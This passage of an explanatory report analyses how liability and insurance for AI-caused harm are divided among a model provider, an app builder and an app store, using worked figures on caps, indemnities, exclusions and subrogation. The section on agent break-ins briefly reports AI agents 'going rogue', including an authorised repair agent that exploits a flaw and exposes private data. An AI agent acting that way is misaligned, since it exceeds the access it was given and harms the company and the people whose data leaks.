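Now suppose B has given no indemnity, and its contract with P caps each company's liability to the other at 100, the fees B paid over the past year. B pays the user the full 900. Without the cap, B would recover 270 from P and 180 from D. The cap cuts its recovery from P to 100, so B bears 620, which is 170 more than its share by fault. If D's terms also limited its liability to USD 50, as Apple's do, B would recover almost nothing from D and bear about 800.

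P could also argue that B's payment to the user was an indirect loss, which these terms usually exclude altogether. B would argue that its right of recourse comes from general law, so a cap on liability "under the Agreement", as in OpenAI's terms, doesn't apply to it. Anthropic's cap is harder to avoid because it covers any damages related to the terms, including those for negligence and strict product liability. If B proved gross negligence under an exception like OpenAI's, it could recover the full 270.

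The user's choice of defendant now changes the final split, even if every company can pay. This table applies if the cap covers recourse in both directions and there is no cap between B and D.

| User collects the 900 from | P bears | B bears | D bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100 | 620 | 180 |
| P | 620 | 100 | 180 |
| D | 270 | 450 | 180 |

If D pays, the cap has no effect, because D is not a party to the contract between P and B. The cap can also hurt P if the user collects from P. Providers usually avoid this by exempting indemnities from the cap. Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt either side's indemnities, but only the builder's indemnity might cover an injury, so in an injury case the exemption mostly benefits the provider.

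### What is left if B is insolvent

An indemnity protects its holder only to the extent that the company that gave it can pay. Suppose B is bankrupt, its estate has 90 to distribute, and the only claims on it come from this injury. Under joint and several liability with proportional reallocation, P bears 486 and D bears 324 with or without the indemnities, because the estate has only 90 either way. If B had other creditors, the indemnities would give P and D larger claims and so a somewhat larger part of the estate.

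Under several liability, the indemnities can reduce what the user recovers. Without them, the user collects 270 from P, 180 from D and all 90 from the estate, for a total of 540. With the indemnities, P and D can also claim their 270 and 180 from the estate. If all the claims rank equally, the user gets only 45 of the 90, P gets 27 and D gets 18, so the user's total falls to 495. Insolvency law may rank some of these claims differently or reject them, but the example shows that a contract can reduce a victim's recovery even though it doesn't bind the victim.

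The duty to defend loses its value in the same way. B's lawyers will probably stop work, so P and D will have to pay for their own. The right to end the contract survives, but it limits only future losses. Apple can terminate its agreement if a developer becomes insolvent, and OpenAI's agreement gives both sides that right.

The cap still works, because P doesn't need anything from B to rely on it. If B had paid the user before going bankrupt, its estate could recover no more than 100 from P. But the cap doesn't protect P against the user, so it doesn't replace a requirement for B to carry insurance. Apple reserves the right to require such insurance for certain types of app, with Apple as an additional insured.

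### Standard terms and limits on them

B's promises might be reasonable if it had negotiated them, but small builders usually accept standard terms as they are. Apple's agreement has more than 76,000 words and 133 defined terms, according to the law firm Freeths' guide to it, *"One more thing…" and 76,000 Words*. If Google changes its Play agreement, a developer who disagrees can only stop using the store. Anthropic can change its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect thirty days later.

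Standard terms sometimes improve without negotiation. Google Cloud gave its customers the copyright indemnities without requiring them to amend their contracts, and Google's change to the Play indemnity helped every developer. Competition for business customers probably explains the Google Cloud indemnities. A builder that needs a place in a dominant app store has less influence.

Colorado voids clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination, while the EU directive lets a manufacturer agree to waive recourse against a small supplier whose software it uses. Under general contract law, California voids terms that exempt a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law, and German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses. A German builder using Anthropic's models may not get that German protection, because Anthropic's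 terms choose Irish law for its European customers.

### Should companies be free to choose the split?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats contract as the starting point for disputes between companies. It makes sense to let the companies decide because they know their own costs and can agree on a price for the risk. As Clyde & Co explain, a model developer may want the company deploying its model to be responsible for testing and oversight. In the worked case, B would then be responsible for the dose check, which it can do most cheaply.

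The price argument is also strong. If nobody takes precautions, the expected yearly loss from one app is 450, and P's 30% share is 135, more than the 100 it earns from B in fees. If B checks doses, the expected loss falls to 180 and P's share to 54. P might sensibly offer a lower fee to builders that accept the risk and a higher one to builders that want P to share it. Without that choice, P might refuse all medical customers, including careful ones.

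The argument against is that B accepted the risk without knowing about P's test results, so it couldn't judge whether the low fee was worth it. A contract that moves a risk to a company that doesn't know about it can't be expected to lead to the right precautions.

An indemnity also weakens P's reasons to be careful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B can't pay anything. Under joint and several liability with proportional reallocation, P would expect to bear 324 per injury of this size without an indemnity. With a full indemnity from B, it would expect to bear only 108, because it would pay only when B couldn't. The lower figure might still justify sending B an existing test report, which costs almost nothing, but it makes an expensive correction to the model much less attractive.

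The best compromise is probably to enforce the split the companies agreed on, except for harm from a danger that the protected company knew about and hid from the other. P would then bear its 270 whatever B had promised. An exception for all negligence, like Google's for the Play store, protects builders more but brings back the dispute over fault percentages that the contract was supposed to avoid. An exception for concealed dangers requires fewer findings, mainly whether P had the test results and whether it sent them to B. It would also have to cover dangers that any competent provider would have found, because otherwise it would reward providers for not testing.

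## Insuring each company's share

A company that owes part of the 900 may not have to pay it itself, because many companies have liability insurance. A policy covers particular kinds of harm, whatever the company's share of the fault, so P, B and D could all be insured without any of their policies covering the user's claim.

### Which policy covers which harm

General liability insurance is the basic policy for harm a business does to outsiders. In the American version, Coverage A covers bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B covers "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Product liability insurance covers injuries from products a company has sold, and insurers often include it in the general policy. Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers customers' losses when software or a technical service fails. Cyber insurance covers hacking, data leaks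 and the business interruption that follows.

| Harm | Policy to check first | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives a wrong dose and injures a user | Product or general liability | An exclusion for generative AI |
| The app leaks medical records | Cyber | A dispute over whether there was a security breach |
| The app gives a pharmacy wrong stock figures, and it loses money | Tech E&O | Wording written before AI |
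| The chatbot defames a doctor | General liability, Coverage B | An exclusion for generative AI |
| A hiring tool discriminates against applicants | Employment practices liability, for the employer | Insurers' demands for proof of bias controls |

Cyber insurance usually excludes physical injury. The standard American cyber form, which PropertyCasualty360 (2021) reproduces, excludes bodily injury, sickness, disease and death. A British cyber policy from Beazley, a large cyber insurer, has a similar exclusion. In 2025 Beazley added injury cover to its American policy, but only for injuries arising solely from a security breach that the customer didn't directly cause. That cover might apply if a hacker had altered B's drug data, but nobody hacked the chatbot in the worked case, so it wouldn't cover the wrong dose.

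Tech E&O policies often exclude bodily injury too, which leaves product or general liability insurance. B may have to be covered, because the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential product liability, in proportion to the device's risk and the company's size.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Until recently most liability policies didn't mention AI, so they covered harm from AI on the same terms as any other harm. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The name comes from "silent cyber", the hacking losses that insurers found themselves covering under ordinary policies about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick thinks AI is following a similar path.

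The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions, which *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
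- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate product liability policies.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, defines generative AI as any machine-learning system whose training lets it produce "content or responses". B's chatbot clearly fits this definition. The word "responses" might also cover simpler systems that few people would call generative.

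CG 40 47 would probably remove B's cover for the wrong dose. B could argue that the injury arose from the missing drug-table check, which is ordinary software. But the exclusion depends on the source of the injury, and the dose came from a language model. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, and Lyons expects new disputes over how far these forms reach. D has the same problem if its policy contains the exclusion, because the user's injury arose out of generative AI even though D's carelessness was in listing the app.

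A plaintiff who claims a design defect, as Megan Garcia did against Character Technologies, may therefore win a judgment against B that no insurance covers.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, so a company could lose cover because its supplier used AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. One of Berkley's forms excluded 39 of the threats. The ISO forms excluded only three, because Leung and colleagues counted only what the published wording directly captured. They warn that a literal reading would exclude many more.

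It is hard to tell how many companies have lost cover. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. Regulators have approved more than 80% of AI exclusion forms, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), but a form affects a customer only once the insurer adds it to their policy. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. He sells replacement cover, so his figure should be treated with caution. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most insurance customers haven't checked their policies, so companies should compare the wording at each renewal.

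### Policies written for AI

Specialist insurers now sell some of the cover that the exclusions remove. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its maximum payout to USD 25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to USD 50 million of cover for harm caused by AI agents. Testudo began selling policies in January 2026.

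Leung and colleagues examined cases where an insurer had taken a visible position on a threat. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these cases, excluded it in 20% and were unclear in the rest. Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper limit because they relied on marketing material and public filings. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 reported AI incidents, which found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although the study recorded no incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

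An app builder like B can be ineligible for a policy that covers the harm its product causes. Testudo's policy covers bodily injury from AI output, but its launch plans excluded companies that sell AI products or adapt general models into specific applications. A pharmacy that offered B's chatbot to its customers might have been able to buy that policy, but B could not. B would need an insurer that accepts developers and a policy that covers bodily injury and medical advice.

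### After the agent break-ins

The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 tested cyber policies more than liability policies. *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* (Snape, 2026) reported in July that specialists expected more claims. Most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied rather than rushing to exclude such attacks, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report based on interviews with executives and analysts. QBE described AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

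*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes a more pessimistic view from Erin Kenneally, whose company sells data to insurers that want to price AI risk. She says insurers are adding AI exclusions to policies faster than they are adding AI coverage. The two accounts are compatible if the exclusions are mostly spreading through general liability and similar policies, while cyber insurers hold on to a market worth nearly USD 15 billion.

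Claims are harder to settle when there is no hacker. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an AI agent into its network to repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the systems and exposes private data. Many policies require unauthorised access, and the company had authorised this agent. Beazley's British wording covers access by an "unauthorised person", which an AI agent is not, but it also covers the use of a system "in an unauthorised manner", which describes the agent's conduct quite well. A policy with only the first phrase might pay nothing for this breach.

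According to Claims Journal, some insurers are also discussing exclusions for cases where a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations at once, or where an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

### When two policies cover the same loss

Suppose that B's app leaks medical records instead of injuring anyone, and the leak costs B 450. B has a cyber policy with a limit (the most it will pay) of 1,000 and a tech E&O policy with a limit of 200. Both cover the leak. On its own, the cyber policy would pay 450 and the E&O policy would pay 200, but B can't collect more than the 450 it lost, so the two insurers have to divide the loss.

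Most policies have an "other insurance" clause for losses that more than one policy covers. In *Century Surety Co. v. United Pacific Insurance*, a 2003 case between insurers, a California court quoted a common version from general liability policies. Under that version, the insurers contribute equal shares if all the policies allow it, and otherwise contribute in proportion to their limits.

IRMI's *contribution by equal shares* explains that each insurer pays the same amount until the smallest limit runs out, and the others then continue paying. For this loss of 450, each insurer pays 200, which exhausts the smaller policy, and the cyber insurer pays the remaining 50. Under IRMI's *contribution by limits*, each insurer pays in proportion to its policy limit. The cyber insurer has 1,000 of the combined 1,200 in limits, so it pays five sixths of the loss.

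Some policies, such as Beazley's British cyber policy, also have a clause that makes them "excess", so they pay only after other insurance has run out. The next table includes this case.

| Rule | Cyber insurer (limit 1,000) | Tech E&O insurer (limit 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250 | 200 |
| By limits | 375 | 75 |
| Cyber policy is excess | 250 | 200 |
| Tech E&O policy is excess | 450 | 0 |

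If both policies have excess clauses, each insurer can insist that the other pay first. American courts usually disregard both clauses and make the insurers share the loss.

Two insurers covering the same company divide a loss between them much as the model provider, the app builder and the distribution platform do. But the insurers' shares depend only on their contracts, because insuring the same company leaves no difference in fault or causation to weigh.

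Equal shares depend on how many policies there are. If B had bought its cyber cover as two policies of 500, the three insurers would pay 150 each, and the cyber side would pay 300 instead of 250. Sharing in proportion to policy limits avoids this, because the two cyber insurers would still pay 375 together. But a limit five times as high rarely costs five times as much, since most losses are small and never reach the upper part of the cover. The premiums B paid are therefore a weak justification for making the insurer with the higher limit pay five times as much toward a small loss.

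An insurer that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the other insurer. IRMI's *primary and noncontributory* explains that California courts base this right on fairness, so it doesn't depend on a contract between the insurers. If the cyber insurer paid all 450, it could recover 200 under equal shares or 75 under sharing by limits.

The right also depends on the other insurer being able to pay. Other insurance usually counts only if it is "valid and collectible", and IRMI's *Other Insurance and the CGL Policy* notes that "collectible" usually requires a solvent insurer. If the tech E&O insurer had failed, the cyber insurer would pay the full 450. If the cyber insurer had failed, the tech E&O insurer would pay only its limit of 200, and B would have to pay the remaining 250.

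These clauses don't divide a loss between P's insurer and B's insurer, because the two policies protect different companies. The exception is when one company's policy also covers another. If D required B to name it as an additional insured, D's 180 would be covered by both its own policy and B's. Platforms often ask for the builder's policy to be "primary and noncontributory", which means that it pays before the platform's policy does, and the builder's insurer can't ask the platform's insurer to share the loss.

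### How an insurer recovers what it paid

Subrogation is the insurer's right to take over its customer's claims against others once it has paid. Suppose B has found a policy that covers the wrong dose, with a limit of 1,000 and a retention (the part of each loss that B bears itself) of 50. The user collects the 900 from B.

1. B pays 50 and its insurer pays 850.
2. The insurer takes over B's right of recourse. With fault shares of 30%, 50% and 20%, that is worth 270 against P and 180 against D.
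3. The insurer sues both, recovers 450 and spends 60 on lawyers.
4. The policy determines who gets the money. Under Beazley's British wording, it goes first to the costs of recovery, then to the insurer, and only then to the retention. The insurer keeps all 450, and B doesn't get its 50 back.

P and D have each borne their share by fault. B has borne 50, and its insurer has borne 460, including the legal costs.

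The app builder might never have brought these claims itself, because it needs the provider's model and the platform's store to stay in business. Its insurer does not have that reason to hold back, so the provider and the platform should not assume that a claim will be dropped because the builder depends on them.

The app builder's insurer generally gets no better rights than the builder had, so the builder's contracts limit what the insurer can recover from the model provider and the distribution platform. If the provider's terms cap its liability to the builder at 100, the insurer can recover only 100 from the provider. If the builder promised to indemnify both companies in full, the insurer can recover nothing from either.

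A waiver of subrogation, the insurer's promise not to pursue a particular company, has a similar effect. Businesses often demand one from their suppliers. The standard American form, Insurance Services Office's *Waiver of Transfer of Rights of Recovery Against Others to Us* (2008), protects only the people or companies it lists. According to InsuranceXDate, it applies only to the extent that the insured company had given up its own claim before the loss. Naming D in the form is therefore not enough if B's contract with D has no waiver. The next table compares these terms, leaving out legal costs.

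| Terms B agreed to before the injury | Recovered from P | Recovered from D | Left with B's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 180 | 400 |
| Cap of 100 on P's liability | 100 | 180 | 570 |
| Waiver in favour of D | 270 | 0 | 580 |
| Full indemnities for P and D | 0 | 0 | 850 |

The waiver only stops B's insurer from claiming against D. It doesn't protect D from a recourse claim by P or from the user, who could have sued D directly.

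Beazley's policy forbids the customer from harming the insurer's rights after an incident. If B released P from liability after the injury to keep its access to P's model, the insurer might refuse to pay some or all of the claim.

An indemnity can also leave B uninsured for what it promised to pay. Many liability policies exclude debts the customer owes only because of a contract, and Beazley's cyber policy has an exclusion for contractual liability. Suppose B's injury policy has a similar exclusion, and the user collects 270 from P, 450 from B and 180 from D. B then owes P and D another 450 under its indemnities, and its insurer might not cover that amount. B could have agreed to the indemnities believing it was insured for the full 900.

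### When one model fails in thousands of apps

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because then a large group of customers has a fairly predictable number of claims each year. Losses may not be independent when many apps run on the same model. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one cause will produce claims on many policies at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 apps that use P's model, and each app has a 1% chance a year of causing an injury that costs EUR 900,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or EUR 9 million. If the injuries are independent, it would receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so EUR 18 million would cover almost any year.

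Now suppose the whole risk comes from one possible fault in the model, which has a 1% chance of appearing and would cause an injury in every app. The insurer still expects EUR 9 million in claims a year on average. But in most years it pays nothing, and in the bad year it owes EUR 900 million. If an insurer has to hold enough capital for that year, and holding capital costs 5% a year, the difference in price is large:

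| | Independent injuries | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per app | EUR 9,000 | EUR 9,000 |
| Capital held | EUR 18 million | EUR 900 million |
| Cost of capital per app | EUR 900 | EUR 45,000 |
| Premium per app, before other costs | EUR 9,900 | EUR 54,000 |

Real apps would fall somewhere in between. A fault in P's model would injure nobody in an app with a working drug-table check. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats agents on a shared model as nearly certain to fail together, so it adds up their risks with no discount for having many agents.

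Leung and colleagues conclude that ordinary insurance can't cover this risk across the whole market, because few customers would pay a premium that reflected the worst case. They found no public product that covers one model's failure across many insurers' customers. A hurricane also causes many claims at once, but insurers can estimate the likely damage from its strength, and they have no similar measure for a faulty model.

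Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models in business use, according to Trout and colleagues. They say the danger is smaller than this suggests because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, many builders keep a second provider ready, and providers can repair faults quickly. A backup helps more with an outage than with a wrong answer, though, because B would switch models only if it noticed the error.

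Using more providers may also help less than expected. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, a study of language models trading in simulated markets, found that more diverse models from more providers did not remove the main cause of correlated failures, because models from different companies still shared underlying assumptions. Trading is very different from medical advice, which can be checked independently against a drug table, but insurers can't measure their exposure just by counting suppliers.

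A change in the law can also cause accumulation. If an appeal court ruled that chatbots are products, expected claims on thousands of existing policies would rise on the same day.

#### Low limits and excluded models

Insurers currently manage accumulation with exclusions and low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit of that size would easily cover the user's injury but only a small part of the losses from a fault that injured thousands. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies need ten to a hundred times as much coverage.

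They also recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including false answers, until insurers can price them. This would protect insurers from the one event that could ruin them, but it would be disastrous for B, because a false answer from P's model injured the user.

The exclusion would also make insurers decide whether the model or the app caused a loss, which Trout and colleagues admit is often impossible without good technical logs. To recover money from P, B would have to show that the model was at fault, but the stronger its evidence, the more likely its own insurer would be to refuse the claim. An exclusion limited to faults that affect many customers at once would keep most of the insurers' protection and leave a single wrong dose covered.

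Even the number of events can be disputed. Suppose the same error in B's app injures ten users, at a cost of 900 each, and B's policy pays up to 1,000 per event after a retention of 50. If the injuries count as ten events, the insurer pays 8,500, provided the policy's yearly limit is high enough. If they count as one, it pays 1,000. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether they counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what links AI losses, such as a single faulty dataset.

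For losses too big for any insurer, Leung and colleagues compare arrangements including joint pools, bonds that pay out after a disaster, and a government guarantee like the US one for terrorism losses. They expect backup suppliers for builders and indemnities from providers to develop first, because neither needs a new institution. Bonds would need a measurable trigger, and an outage or a model's withdrawal may be a poor measure of how many people were hurt.

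### Will insurers make AI companies more careful?

An insurer loses money when its customers cause harm, so it has a reason to demand precautions. Some scholars conclude that insurers can act as private regulators.

The best-known example is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Its standards later became part of building codes. Trout and colleagues point to a standard for devices that detect dangerous electrical arcs. The national electrical code adopted this standard in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The devices probably contributed, but a fall over 23 years could have many causes, and much of the standard's force came from the code.

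AIUC ties its AI coverage to an audit against its own standard, with quarterly performance tests. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised USD 10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

Other evidence suggests that insurance may do little to make AI safer. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies have no reason to make it safer. Testudo advertised that its policy would involve no invasive or time-consuming audits, which suggests that insurers may compete by asking less of their customers. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Kenneally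 told Hinton that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents, so insurers that rely on their usual questionnaires may be checking the wrong things.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most careful case that insurance can reduce harm. Insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful because somebody else pays, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's demands outweigh that effect. Trout sees the most potential in catastrophes that hurt people other than the product's customers, and much less in small risks and product accidents, where customers and ordinary liability already put pressure on companies. He doubts that insurers will make developers of the most advanced AI more careful without government help, and suggests requiring those developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. Trout works for AIUC,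 so his doubts about the unaided market are more credible than his enthusiasm for insurance.

By that account, the wrong dose is a poor candidate, since it is a product accident with a modest loss. But insurance could still matter if B has little money. B's dose check costs 40 a year and lowers the chance of an injury from 50% to 20%. If B has only 100 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so the check saves it 30 a year on average and isn't worth buying. If P requires B to insure the full 900 and the insurer charges the expected loss, the premium is 450 without the check and 180 with it, so spending 40 on the check cuts B's premium by 270.

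An insurer can encourage an app builder to check doses by charging a lower premium for medical apps that do so, but this works only if the insurer can confirm that the check exists and keeps working after each update. If the insurer charges every medical app the same premium, the builder saves nothing on insurance by checking doses. The builder also has less reason to prevent injuries than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for them.
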